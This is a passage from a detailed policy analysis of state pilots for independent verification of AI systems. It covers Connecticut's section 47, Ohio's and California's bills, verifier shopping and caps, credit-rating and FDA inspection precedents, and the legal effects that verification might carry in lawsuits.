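1. The verification process is ineffective or misleading, for example because the verifier didn't test against its own metrics and targets.
2. The verifier broke a condition or requirement of the section.
3. It isn't an independent third party.
4. A verified model caused the type of harm that the verifier's programme was supposed to prevent, and the harm reflects a material deficiency in the programme's methods, standards or processes.
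5. The verifier's continued participation would not be in the public interest.

The first ground is the most useful because the commissioner doesn't have to wait for an injury. If a second team repeated a verifier's tests and got much worse results, the commissioner could act immediately. The second ground covers clear failures, such as a missing annual report. The third will be harder to apply until the department defines independence, since it is unclear whether a verifier with one dominant client would qualify.

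The fifth ground is so broad that it weakens the limits in the others. A commissioner who couldn't prove a material deficiency after a widely reported death could remove the verifier in the public interest instead. Some flexibility makes sense in a short pilot, when nobody can foresee every problem. But a strict verifier might worry that a company it had failed would get politicians to pressure the commissioner. Requiring written reasons for every removal would reduce that worry. Section 47 doesn't require reasons or a hearing, though the state's general rules on administrative procedure may.

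The section also doesn't specify whether clients keep their verifications after their verifier loses approval. Those verifications should end if the verifier's tests were worthless, but if it lost approval because a developer bought it, its earlier tests may still be sound. The department should decide this in advance, because companies will want to know before they pay for a verification.

### When is one failure more than bad luck?

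The fourth ground is the hardest to apply. The crisis chatbot in the earlier example could fail in 1,000 of its 100,000 crisis conversations a year and still meet its 1% target. If a user dies after one of those failures, the chatbot has failed at what the verifier tested, but the verifier never promised that this wouldn't happen.

A failure is evidence against a verifier's methods only to the extent that it is more likely with bad methods than with good ones. Among 100,000 conversations, at least one miss is practically certain whether the true rate is 1% or 3%, so one miss is almost no evidence about the methods.

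A catastrophe is different. Suppose a sound verification means that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster in a year, while a deficient one lets through models with a 1 in 100 chance. Before anything goes wrong, an official thinks there is a 10% chance that the verifier's methods are deficient. If a disaster then happens, the probability becomes

(0.10 × 0.01) / (0.10 × 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.0001) ≈ 92%.

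So the rarer a failure is supposed to be, the more a single one counts against the verifier.

For common failures, the department has to measure how often they occur, which it could do by having someone review 1,000 real crisis conversations. A chatbot that misses 1% of crises would miss ten on average, and would miss 16 or more only about 5% of the time. Sixteen misses would be a good reason to investigate, and thirty would be hard to explain as bad luck. Even then, the fault may lie with the company if the rate rose because it changed the chatbot without telling the verifier.

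One ordinary failure can still expose a bad method if it leads investigators to a kind of conversation that the verifier forgot to test. Suppose the person who died had written in Spanish, and the verifier had tested only in English. Investigators could test the stored version of the chatbot on 200 variations of that conversation. If it failed on two, the original failure was probably bad luck, but if it failed on 80, the chatbot has a general problem with Spanish.

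Whether that problem is "material" depends on how many users it affects. If 5% of crisis conversations are in Spanish and the chatbot misses 40% of them, those misses alone amount to 2% of all crisis conversations, twice the target. If only 0.1% are in Spanish, the same miss rate adds 0.04%.

Investigators must also guard against hindsight. After almost any failure, they could define a narrow category in which the chatbot does badly, such as messages from nurses on night shifts. They should blame the verifier only if a competent one would have included that category beforehand. If the company's records showed thousands of Spanish-speaking users, the verifier should have tested in Spanish, but it should not be blamed for missing slang that appeared a week after the test.

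Ohio's bill would require the attorney general to revoke a verifier's licence whenever a verified model caused a material harm of the type the verifier was trying to prevent, with no need to show a deficiency. This rule is simple, and a verifier couldn't avoid revocation with technical excuses. But even a careful verifier could lose its licence. Suppose a verifier has four clients, each with 100,000 crisis conversations a year and a miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate. If one miss in a thousand leads to a serious injury, the clients will cause an average of two such injuries a year. The chance of at least one is 86%, so the verifier would probably lose its licence in its first year.

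The attorney general could give the verifier a chance to "cure" the problem if the public interest required it. That would soften the rule, though a verifier with sound methods would seem to have nothing to cure. Verifiers might protect themselves by avoiding large clients or the most dangerous risks, which most need checking.

The FRONTIER Act would require officials to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified posed an unacceptable catastrophic risk, even if no disaster had happened. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had failed to carry it out. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report weaknesses in writing. The exception doesn't protect a verifier that missed a danger nobody could have foreseen.

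The bill and Ohio's bill would also require revocation when new technology makes a verifier's methods obsolete. Connecticut has no separate ground for this, but the commissioner could call obsolete methods ineffective under the first ground.

Connecticut's rule is the fairest of the three for harms that happen at a low but expected rate. It is also the hardest to administer, because the department needs the stored model, the original tests and someone who can rerun them. The commissioner can require verifiers to keep and share this material from the start. Until an investigation is complete, suspension is usually better than revocation, because it stops new verifications without ending a sound verifier's business over one unlucky case.

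### Criteria for choosing verifiers

Connecticut could choose among its applicants by these criteria:

- **Independence from the AI industry.** The Ohio General Assembly bill and the U.S. House of Representatives bill both make this a condition of a licence, and both provide for rules on disclosing sources of funding.
- **An adequate plan for each risk.** Ohio's bill would limit a licence to the risks that the applicant can actually test for.
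- **Technical staff.** California's agency must consider whether an applicant has enough people with the right expertise, according to the law in GovBuddy.
- **No checking of one's own work.** The registry law in CalMatters bars auditors from evaluating systems they helped to design, and from assigning anyone who had a material role in the audited work as the client's employee in the previous 12 months.
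- **A way to keep tests current.** The FRONTIER Act would require every applicant to explain how its methods will keep pace with AI development.
- **Accuracy when somebody re-checks the results.** As Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat, credentials alone don't guarantee honest reports.

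## Why a government might approve only a few verifiers

Section 47 requires Connecticut's Department of Consumer Protection to approve "not more than five" verifiers. It sets no minimum, so the department could comply by approving only one. On a literal reading, the department could also approve none, though it would then have nothing to evaluate. The fire inspection pilot in the same act does have a minimum, and the fire marshal may replace any municipality that withdraws.

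The Connecticut General Assembly gave no reason in section 47 for capping the number of verifiers at five. A supporter of the cap could argue that a small agency can supervise only a few verifiers, that few organisations have the necessary skill, that officials learn more by watching a few verifiers closely, and that companies have less room to shop around for a lenient one. The supervision argument is a good one for a pilot. Verifier shopping is a real danger, but a shared record of refusals would do more to prevent it than a cap.

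### Supervision, skill and learning

The department's budget estimate for the pilot covers one project manager. If the manager can spend 900 hours a year on supervision, five verifiers would get 180 hours each and twenty would get 45. In 180 hours the manager can read a verifier's annual report, look through a sample of its test conversations and arrange for someone to repeat a few of the tests, but 45 hours might not allow much more than reading the report.

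A state could hire more supervisors instead of turning verifiers away, and Ohio's bill would pay for them with licence fees. Connecticut can't easily expand supervision during its pilot because section 47 provides for no fee. If the programme becomes permanent, legislators can introduce one, and this reason for a cap will mostly disappear.

The argument from skill is weaker than it looks, because the department can reject incompetent applicants without a cap. A cap of five has an effect only when a sixth competent organisation applies, and then it excludes an organisation that could do the work. Sixteen specialist firms took part in Singapore's pilot, so a sixth applicant is plausible, although those firms didn't need a government's approval.

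A better argument for approving only a few verifiers is based on the department's skill rather than the applicants'. Officials who have never judged an AI tester will make mistakes, and with five verifiers they can make at most five bad approvals. That is a sensible reason to start small, and also to leave some places empty at first, which is allowed because there is no minimum number of verifiers.

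One drawback of starting small is that the first verifiers approved may become hard to displace. By 2031 they will have clients, a stock of test conversations and several years of dealings with the department, all of which a newcomer will lack even if its tests are better. The five will also have a reason to lobby for keeping the cap if the programme becomes permanent.

Officials should learn more about how verification works from a pilot if they can observe each verifier closely. An official who knows five verifiers well can find out why one failed a chatbot that another would have passed, or why a reassessment took three months. Annual reports from thirty verifiers would be less likely to include such details. However, five verifiers are too few to produce reliable averages.

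The verifiers may also be too few to compare. If five verifiers separately cover crisis referrals, medical advice, data leaks, fraud and discrimination in hiring, no two will test for the same thing. A company with a medical chatbot would have to accept one verifier's price and waiting time. Capacity could be tight too. If each verifier can complete 20 verifications a year, the five could complete 75 in the nine months they might have before the evaluation is due, and some of those would be reassessments of models that have changed.

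Five organisations that each cover a different risk don't compete with one another, which is a problem for the market argument for private verification. Fathom describes its model as a "marketplace of independent, accredited evaluators". Connecticut could reasonably test verification now and introduce competition later, but the pilot would then provide almost no evidence for Fathom's claim that competing expert bodies can keep pace with AI.

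### Verifier shopping

Verifier shopping means going from one verifier to the next until one gives a favourable finding. Suppose that a chatbot is unsafe, and that each verifier has a 10% chance of passing it by mistake, independently of the others. A developer that is free to try *n* verifiers will get at least one pass with probability

1 − 0.9^*n*.

With one verifier that is 10%, with five it is 41%, and with twenty it is 88%.

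Shopping also makes verification less informative to customers. Suppose that half of the chatbots that companies submit are unsafe, that each verifier independently passes a safe one 90% of the time and an unsafe one 10% of the time, and that every company keeps trying until it passes or runs out of verifiers. With one verifier, 90% of verified chatbots are safe. With five, 71% are safe. With twenty, 53% are safe, compared with 50% if nobody tested them.

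Few real companies would be so persistent. A developer with an unsafe chatbot and twenty verifiers to choose from would make about nine attempts on average and, at $50,000 each, spend around $440,000. A small company would probably fix the chatbot instead, but a large one that expects lawsuits might pay.

A developer's choice of verifiers depends on how many test for the same risk. If only one of Connecticut's five verifiers covers crisis referrals, a developer that wants that verification has only one option. A cap on the number of verifiers also doesn't stop a developer from repeatedly retaking the same verifier's tests.

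#### A shared record of refusals

The simplest remedy is for verifiers to tell each other which companies they have refused. Under a strict rule, one verifier's refusal would apply to all of them until the company fixed the fault. An unsafe chatbot that had not been fixed would then get only one attempt, and its chance of passing would be 10% however many verifiers the state had approved. Twenty verifiers with this rule would therefore be much safer than five without it.

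If verifiers wrongly refuse 10% of safe chatbots, the strict rule would make one in ten companies with a safe chatbot fix a fault that doesn't exist. A milder rule would let a refused company try another verifier, but require that verifier to read the refusal, test for the reported fault, and explain in writing if it disagrees. If this cut the chance of a mistaken pass from 10% to 2% at every attempt after the first, an unsafe chatbot's overall chance of passing would be 17% with five verifiers and 39% with twenty.

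Section 47 does not expressly require verifiers to report refusals, but the commissioner could ask them to include every refusal, and the reasons for it, in the data they must share. Some companies might stay out of a voluntary pilot if a failure would stay on their record. The milder rule reduces that risk, particularly if only verifiers and the department can see the record.

#### When verifiers make the same mistakes

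The 41% and 88% also depend on verifiers making mistakes independently, which is unlikely because they read the same research and may buy the same test sets. Suppose every verifier tests only in English, and 5% of unsafe chatbots behave unsafely only in Spanish. All the verifiers will pass those chatbots. If each verifier still passes 10% of unsafe chatbots overall, a developer's chance of at least one pass falls from 41% to 28% with five verifiers, and from 88% to 68% with twenty.

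| Verifiers a developer can try | Independent mistakes, no record | Milder record of refusals | Shared blind spot, no record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 17% | 28% |
| 20 | 88% | 39% | 68% |

If all the verifiers ran the same test and always got the same results, companies would gain nothing by shopping around, because a chatbot that failed once would fail everywhere. But a chatbot whose faults the test missed would pass at the first attempt, and neither a second opinion nor a record of refusals would catch it. A government that wants verifiers to try different methods, as Connecticut apparently does, has to accept that this gives companies more reason to shop around.

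Developers will go first to a verifier with a reputation for leniency. If one applicant in twenty is lax in a way that officials can't detect from its application, the chance of approving at least one lax verifier is 23% with five approvals and 64% with twenty. A cap on approvals therefore helps. A record of refusals helps less, because a developer that starts with the lax verifier may never be refused. To catch that verifier, the department would have to repeat some of its tests.

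### What happened to credit ratings

Credit rating agencies offer some evidence on these questions. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the grade, so the agencies face the same pressure as a verifier that depends on its clients' fees. Governments also rely on their ratings. For instance, a bank may have to hold more capital against a poorly rated bond.

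In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, began to recognise particular agencies whose ratings would count for such purposes. It kept the list short, and mergers had reduced it to three by the end of 2000: Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. In the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006, Congress replaced the SEC's informal recognition with registration open to any agency that met the statutory conditions. By 2008 the list had grown to ten.

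The newcomers made little difference at first. In March 2008 Paul Atkins, then an SEC commissioner, said that three agencies still had more than 90% of the market, and he blamed the SEC's approach for limiting competition. The law was only eighteen months old, and large agencies with long track records might have dominated without any official list. Still, their continued dominance is what one would expect if a short list entrenches the firms on it, so lifting Connecticut's cap in 2031 might not undo its effects quickly.

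*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines whether more competition made ratings better by studying the growth of Fitch, a minor agency until a new management team recapitalised it in 1989. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied by industry. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 8% to 28% in construction, but only from 12% to 15% in a group of transport industries that includes airlines and pipelines. Becker and Milbourn could therefore check whether Moody's and S&P behaved differently where Fitch had become a serious rival.

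As Fitch's share of an industry grew, the two older agencies' ratings got worse. They gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one analysis, when Fitch's market share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated as investment grade, the safer category. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

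Becker and Milbourn largely rule out ratings shopping as the explanation for this. Moody's and S&P rated essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the borrower paid, so a company couldn't make a bad rating disappear by going to Fitch. They point instead to reputation. An agency gives up easy money today by being strict because a good reputation will bring in profits later. When a rival is likely to take some of those later profits, a good reputation is worth less and the agency has less reason to be strict.

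If they are right, a cap of five verifiers for the same risk could easily be too high, because quality fell with only three agencies. A government that wanted to protect verifiers' reputations by limiting competition might have to approve only two, which would risk high prices and long queues.

One objection to the study is that Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where default was already hard to predict. Becker and Milbourn tested this by checking whether companies' accounts also predicted default less well where Fitch was strong, and found that they didn't. They also addressed some other possible causes by using only Fitch's 1995 market shares to predict its later growth. But the economists Bae, Kang and Wang re-examined the question in 2015, using a different method to account for unobserved differences between industries, and found no relationship between Fitch's market share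 and the level of ratings. The finding is therefore less secure than its frequent use in policy debates suggests.

Competition has also had better effects elsewhere. Becker and Milbourn cite research finding that S&P's entry as a second agency improved the content of insurance companies' ratings, and another study in which competition had positive effects among analysts who forecast companies' earnings. Those analysts get their income indirectly from investors, not from the companies they write about. Everyone also soon learns whether an earnings forecast was right, whereas a corporate bond may not mature until ten or twenty years after its first rating.

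The speed of feedback matters for AI as well. Customers could learn within months that a verified chatbot gives bad medical advice, so concern for its reputation might keep a verifier honest even if it has several competitors. For a risk such as AI helping people make biological weapons, years may pass without any sign that a verifier's tests were poor. A government therefore has more reason to limit the number of verifiers for such risks, or to check their work itself.

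Shopping may be worse in AI than it was in corporate bonds, because a company can refuse to cooperate. A better comparison is structured products, which are securities assembled from many loans. An agency can't rate these from public records, so an issuer can avoid an unwelcome rating by withholding information. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a complaint that parts of the ratings market penalise quality, because the business goes to whichever agency demands the smallest safety cushion for its top grade. Verifiers also depend on their clients for access, so a Connecticut verifier, unlike Moody's with corporate bonds, can't publish a finding on a chatbot it was never allowed to examine properly.

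### Europe's shortage of assessors

Verifiers can be scarce even without a cap on their number, as in the European Union. The EU's AI Act requires some high-risk systems, including certain biometric tools and AI in products such as medical devices, to be assessed by a "notified body". This is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to check products against EU law. The Act does not limit the number of notified bodies.

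They have still been slow to appear. In March 2026 the testing company DEKRA announced that it was the first organisation accredited to assess biometric AI under the Act, according to Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems*. The Dutch Accreditation Council had examined its competence. An accredited body must also be designated under the Act before it can carry out these assessments.

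Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects that designation procedures may not start until early 2027, because the EU and its member states must first adopt implementing rules. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and have them assess all the medical AI that needs it. The association complains that legislators left almost two years largely unused.

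The shortage has already affected the law. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI, partly because standards and national authorities were late. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as biometrics and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The regulation also contains two measures to increase the supply of assessors. Bodies that work under more than one product law can apply once, and bodies already designated under those laws may, under certain conditions, assess the AI in such products for 18 months from 27 July 2026.

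That temporary permission runs out in late January 2028, about six months before the requirements for those products begin. A body that hasn't obtained its AI designation by then may have to stop assessing AI just as demand peaks. Testing firms will also hesitate to hire specialists for this work because it may never arrive. In September 2026 the German testing association TÜV-Verband warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* that a reform of medical device law might take medical devices out of the AI Act altogether.

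This suggests that Connecticut's cap may never matter. If experienced European testing companies need years to get ready, the department may struggle to find five good applicants by 2028. But Europe's difficulties come partly from its procedures, which are much more complicated than Connecticut's. A shortage would also do less damage in Connecticut, where a company that can't find a verifier can still sell its chatbot. If legislators later made verification compulsory and kept the cap, they could face the same problem as Europe.

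European Union authorities will use a list of codes to specify which types of AI system each body may assess. The codes cover the product a system belongs to, the biometric task it performs and the technology it uses, and a body may assess only the types for which it has been designated. With a similar list, Connecticut could count the verifiers for each risk. The state would learn more about competition from knowing that it had two verifiers for crisis referrals and two for medical advice than from knowing that it had five in total.

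### California's open list

California's Government Operations Agency will decide who qualifies as an IVO, and the law doesn't cap how many it can designate. A good auditor that applies late can still be approved, and the agency won't have to choose between competent applicants. But each designation will add to the agency's supervisory work, and the law gives it no way to limit the number to what it can handle.

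Since California doesn't give verified status to models, a company there has less to gain from shopping around for a favourable verifier. It could still hire several IVOs and show its customers only the most favourable report. The state wouldn't learn of this from the IVOs' annual reports, which don't have to include findings.

The agency could deal with the problem in its criteria, which the law in GovBuddy requires it to align with existing professional auditing standards where practicable. American standards for financial audits already require a new auditor to question the previous one, with the client's permission, about matters such as disagreements with management. The agency could likewise require an IVO to ask each client which other IVOs had assessed the model, seek permission to speak to them, and state in its report if the client refused.

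## What verification is worth to a company

A company has reason to hire a verifier, or to shop around for a favourable one, only if verification is worth more than the fee. Verification is voluntary in Connecticut and California, and would be in Ohio, so legislators have tried to make it attractive, mainly by giving it some effect in court.

### Four legal effects

A verification can affect a lawsuit over an injury in four ways. From strongest to weakest, they are:

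1. Immunity: the injured person can't win, even if the company was careless.
2. A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care: the court assumes that the company was careful until the injured person disproves it.
3. Admissible evidence: the company may tell the jury about the verification, and the jury decides how much weight it deserves.
4. No effect: the court decides the case as if nobody had verified the product.

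| Scheme | Legal effect | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 813, March 2025 version | Immunity | Doesn't cover intentional misconduct |
| Ohio's House Bill 628 (proposed) | Strong presumption against liability | The injury must come from a risk that the verifier checked |
| California's Senate Bill 813, May 2025 version | Weak presumption of reasonable care | Protects only the developer |
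| California's Senate Bill 813, as enacted | Admissible evidence | The audit must follow a standard the state has identified |
| Connecticut's section 47, private lawsuits | Admissible evidence | Only for personal injury or property damage within the verified scope |
| Connecticut's section 47, cases brought by the state | No effect | None |

The Ohio General Assembly bill comes closer to immunity than the word "presumption" suggests. To overcome the presumption, the injured person must show that the company engaged in intentional, wilful or reckless misconduct, misled the verifier, broke a promise or condition, hid a newly identified risk, or ignored a required correction. Ordinary carelessness alone isn't enough. The proof must be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases, where a claim need only be more likely true than not. The misconduct must also have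 been a proximate cause of the injury, meaning a cause direct enough for the law to count.

California's final wording is much weaker. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit of the system against a state-identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the text in GovBuddy. An injured person could presumably use a critical audit, just as a company could use a good one. The clause doesn't require the auditor to be an IVO, so a company seems to gain nothing in court by choosing one.

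The Connecticut General Assembly set narrower limits. A company may use its verification only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage, and only for a harm within the verification's state-approved scope. It can't use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. A company also loses the benefit if it acted wilfully, wantonly or recklessly, materially misled the verifier, or failed to make a required correction.

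These limits exclude some of the harms the pilot is meant to prevent. A company could pay a verifier to test its chatbot for leaks of personal data, but if customers later sued over a leak, the company couldn't use the result as evidence unless the leak had also injured someone or damaged property. Without section 47, a judge might have allowed that evidence under the ordinary rules, so the section may leave a verified company worse off in such cases.

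The exclusion for reckless companies has a drafting problem. It removes the whole rule on evidence, including the ban on using a verification against the state, so on a literal reading a reckless company would face fewer restrictions than a careful one. A court would probably reject that reading, but legislators could easily fix the wording.

### One lawsuit under each rule

Suppose a man on the blood thinner warfarin asks a company's chatbot whether he can also take ibuprofen for his back, and it tells him he can. The combination makes bleeding more likely, and he ends up in hospital and sues the company for $400,000. A verifier had tested the chatbot for dangerous advice about medicines, and the chatbot had met the target. But in the month before the injury, five users had complained to the company about the same advice, and nobody had read their complaints.

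Under immunity, the company wins by showing that its chatbot held a valid certificate on the day of the injury. The complaints make no difference, because the company's failure to read them was careless but not intentional.

Under California's May 2025 presumption, the court starts by assuming that the company took reasonable care. If the person suing produces complaints that the court finds contradict this assumption, the trial goes ahead much as it would have without the presumption. People who sue for negligence normally have to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption would mainly help companies against people with little evidence.

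Ohio's presumption would be much harder for him to overcome. He could argue that the company hid a newly identified risk, but the company could reply that it hadn't identified the risk because nobody had read the complaints. He would have a better case if the verifier's rules required companies to forward all complaints, since failing to disclose required information is also a ground for overcoming the presumption. A verifier in Ohio should therefore include such a rule, because without it the verifier's clients will be safer in court if they don't read complaints.

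If the verification is only evidence, the jury hears about both the good test results and the unread complaints. It might decide that the company chose a sound product but ignored a clear warning. In Connecticut the man would also argue that ignoring five complaints was reckless. If the judge agreed, the company could not rely on section 47, so the two sides might have to argue about recklessness before the jury heard about the verification.

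If the verification has no effect, the company must defend itself with other evidence that it took care, as it would have to if Connecticut's attorney general brought a case over the same advice.

The value of each rule to a company depends on how often it expects to be sued. If it expects *N* such lawsuits a year, each for damages *D*, and verification lowers the chance of losing from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the verification saves it on average

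*N* × *D* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁)

a year. The chances in the table are invented, and the calculation leaves out legal fees and reputation.

| Legal effect | Chance that the man wins | Yearly value with ten lawsuits a year | Yearly value with one lawsuit every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | $0 | $0 |
| Admissible evidence | 55% | $200,000 | $4,000 |
| California's 2025 presumption | 50% | $400,000 | $8,000 |
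| Ohio's presumption | 20% | $1.6 million | $32,000 |
| Immunity | 0% | $2.4 million | $48,000 |

If verification costs $50,000 a year, the company with ten lawsuits would pay for it under every rule except "no effect", which ranks last. The company with one lawsuit every five years wouldn't pay for it even to get immunity. Legal protection therefore mostly attracts companies that expect many lawsuits, either because they have many customers or because their products are dangerous. This would help Connecticut avoid a pilot made up only of careful companies, but strong legal protection would then cover the companies that injure the most people.

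### How California dropped its immunity clause

The March 2025 version of Senate Bill 813 made certification an affirmative defence, so a defendant who proved it would win even if everything in the complaint was true. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing that April, described this as "near total immunity". The defence would have protected anyone an injured person sued, including companies that only used the certified product.

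In one example from the analysis, a company buys certified software for self-driving cars. It notices serious safety problems but sends the cars out anyway, and one car kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. Likewise, if a certified companion chatbot encouraged a user to commit suicide, the user's family couldn't use the right to sue that another bill was about to create.

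The California Senate Judiciary Committee's two main objections were that people injured through carelessness would have to bear their own losses and that companies would lose a reason to be careful. Once certified, a developer would have little financial reason to look for new dangers. A company using the product would even have a reason not to look, since nobody could accuse it of intentionally causing a harm it didn't know about. The certifier wouldn't have to pay either, because the bill's only penalty for a bad certifier was the loss of its designation.

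A coalition of technology and children's advocacy groups pointed out that the shield would also keep protecting the developer while the Attorney General was trying to remove the certifier's designation, and even while the certifier was preparing to withdraw the certificate.

The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace immunity with the presumption, and the committee approved the bill by 10 votes to 0. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations then warned that the presumption could make trials more complex, costing about $10,500 for each eight-hour day in court.

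By January 2026 the presumption was also gone. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) lists no legal protection among the bill's provisions and does not explain the change. TechNet still opposed the bill, but now complained that the framework "lacks clear incentives". In July the bill's author accepted an amendment containing the present sentence on evidence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) attributes this and other amendments to feedback from interested groups.

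In January, the registered opponents still included trial lawyers, children's advocates and digital rights campaigners. By July only three business groups were left, and one of them would have accepted an amended bill. The Senate gave its final approval in August by 37 votes to 0. The loss of the shield may not explain all of this, because other parts of the bill had changed too. But it removed the consumer groups' main objection, and it left a law that offers companies very little.

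### Should verification protect a company in court?

Supporters of a legal reward argue that few companies will volunteer without one. A company that seeks verification pays the fee, opens its systems to outsiders and risks an embarrassing failure, while a competitor that doesn't faces the same law. Fathom told California's senators that the bill aligned business incentives with reducing legal risk. In return, the 2025 version required certified developers to exercise "heightened care", which is more than negligence law normally requires.

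The Consumer Attorneys of California replied that courts already consider whether a company followed sound safety standards. A company that meets a verifier's good standards can show this to a jury and will probably benefit, while one that meets only poor standards doesn't deserve protection. This is a strong argument against immunity, but it doesn't fully answer the point about volunteers. A company can't predict what a jury will think, so it may not pay $50,000 now for an uncertain advantage years later.

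The same uncertainty has a benefit, because a company that could still lose in court has a reason to keep reading the complaints it receives after it passes verification. A company with legal immunity depends on its verifier to notice that something has changed.

Whether immunity does more good than harm depends on how many injuries verification prevents. Suppose chatbots injure 100 people a year, and verification would prevent 40% of the injuries caused by any chatbot whose maker joins. If verification counts only as evidence, companies responsible for a tenth of the injuries join, so 96 people are injured and all of them can sue. If it gives immunity, every company joins, so 60 people are injured, 36 fewer, but none of them can recover damages. If immunity also made companies less careful and their products caused 60% more injuries, the number injured would return to 96.

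A legislature could soften this choice by requiring verified companies to pay into a fund that compensates injured people regardless of fault, much as workers' compensation does for workplace accidents. Companies' costs would be predictable, and injured people would be compensated even if the verification was faulty. A company would still have a reason to prevent injuries if its contribution rose with those its product caused. None of the versions in California, Ohio or Connecticut includes such a fund.

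### Medical-device makers had little reason to volunteer

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has tested whether companies will voluntarily pay for outside inspections. The agency was supposed to inspect American factories that made medium-risk and high-risk medical devices every two years, but often took five or six. In 2002 Congress told it to accredit outside organisations that could inspect factories instead. A manufacturer could pay one of them for an inspection or wait for the FDA to do it for free.

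There was no shortage of inspectors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Medical Devices* (2007) that the FDA received 23 applications in the first year and found 19 applicants qualified. The law capped the number at 15, so the FDA scored the applications and accepted the best 15. One soon withdrew, and two more joined later.

Those 16 organisations carried out only two independent inspections between March 2004, when the first of them was ready to work alone, and October 2006. In that period, the FDA carried out up to 277 inspections that an accredited organisation might have done instead. Marcia Crosse of the GAO told Congress that the number of independent inspections had reached five by January 2008, after nearly four years (Crosse, 2008, *Medical Devices*).

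GAO interviewed the FDA, four accredited organisations, three industry associations and six manufacturers about the causes. This was a small sample, and its members were partly guessing at other companies' motives, but several of the causes they named would also apply to AI:

- Manufacturers had to pay for something that the FDA did free of charge.
- A factory that might otherwise have waited years for an inspection would get one soon, and the result could lead to regulatory action. One industry representative wondered why anyone would pay for an inspection that might close the factory.
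- The main benefit was uncertain. Manufacturers hoped that one visit could satisfy American and foreign regulators together, but some doubted that it would.
- Some preferred to wait until the organisation that already inspected them for other countries had finished its FDA training.

Training was also a bottleneck. Each inspector had to complete three joint inspections with the FDA, and too few factories volunteered to host them. By October 2006 only seven of the 16 organisations had an inspector cleared to work alone, and by January 2008 eight did.

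Congress relaxed the eligibility rules in 2007, and one large manufacturer told Crosse that it was arranging inspections of 20 factories. But an FDA official reported little change in the industry's interest, according to FDAnews' *Devicemakers Still Leery of Using Third-Party Inspection Program*.

Connecticut will avoid the training problem because it doesn't require joint inspections. Its offer is weaker than the FDA's in other ways, because Connecticut carries out no routine inspections of chatbots that verification could replace, and a company that forgoes verification isn't examined at all.

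Fear of regulatory action may also deter companies from seeking verification. Section 47 bars evidence of verification from the state's enforcement cases but doesn't mention evidence of failed verification, so the attorney general might be able to use a failed test against a company, even though the company couldn't have used a pass in its defence. Legislators could fix this by barring the state from using a failed test if the company corrects the fault within a set time. They would have to make an exception for companies that already knew about the fault, or the worst ones could use verification to clear their records.

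### Rewards outside court

A regulator can reward companies by accepting an outside check in place of its own. The FDA does this under the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), an international scheme in which one audit serves several countries' regulators. According to FDA's *Third party inspection devices*, the scheme became fully operational in January 2017 after a pilot, and the agency accepts its audit reports in place of routine inspections. Manufacturers therefore get the combined inspection that the earlier programme had only made possible. Connecticut could offer something similar only if AI companies had another duty that verification could satisfy.

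Governments can also reward verified companies by favouring their products when they buy. The California Senate Judiciary Committee suggested that the trust of consumers, businesses and government purchasing officers might be enough of a reward without immunity. But neither Connecticut's section 47 nor California's law gives verified products preference in public purchasing. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill on purchasing standards for automated decision systems, partly because it would have disrupted projects already under way.

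Connecticut could reward verification without changing liability law. For example, a state hospital could give extra points to bidders whose medical chatbots have passed independent checks for dangerous advice. This would reward companies that want public contracts, including careful ones that are rarely sued and so gain little from protection in court. Insurers could also charge verified companies less, but they would first need evidence that verified products lead to fewer claims.

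### When the law requires an audit

Illinois's Senate Bill 315 requires developers that make the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The state therefore doesn't need to reward companies for volunteering. Careless developers above the threshold can't opt out, so the audits won't cover only the safest companies.

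The auditor's report must include findings on compliance, describe the audit methods, name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can see the reports, and that developers must publish summaries.

A mandate also has weaknesses. A developer with a dangerous model can still pass the Illinois audit, and the revenue threshold excludes most companies that sell chatbots for medical advice or companionship. A compulsory audit can become a formality if companies hire the least demanding auditors, as many factories in Gujarat did.

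Mandates are also harder to pass. By July 2026 California had not enacted any audit requirement for AI systems, although many bills had contained one. Legislators removed audit requirements from the state's bills on advanced models and companion chatbots before passing them.

Illinois may have succeeded partly because OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported its bill. In 2024, Anthropic argued that a testing system should develop through trial and error before becoming a legal requirement, but by June 2026 it was calling for mandatory tests. A company that already pays for outside evaluations has a commercial reason to want its competitors to pay for them too, though it may also believe the risks have grown.

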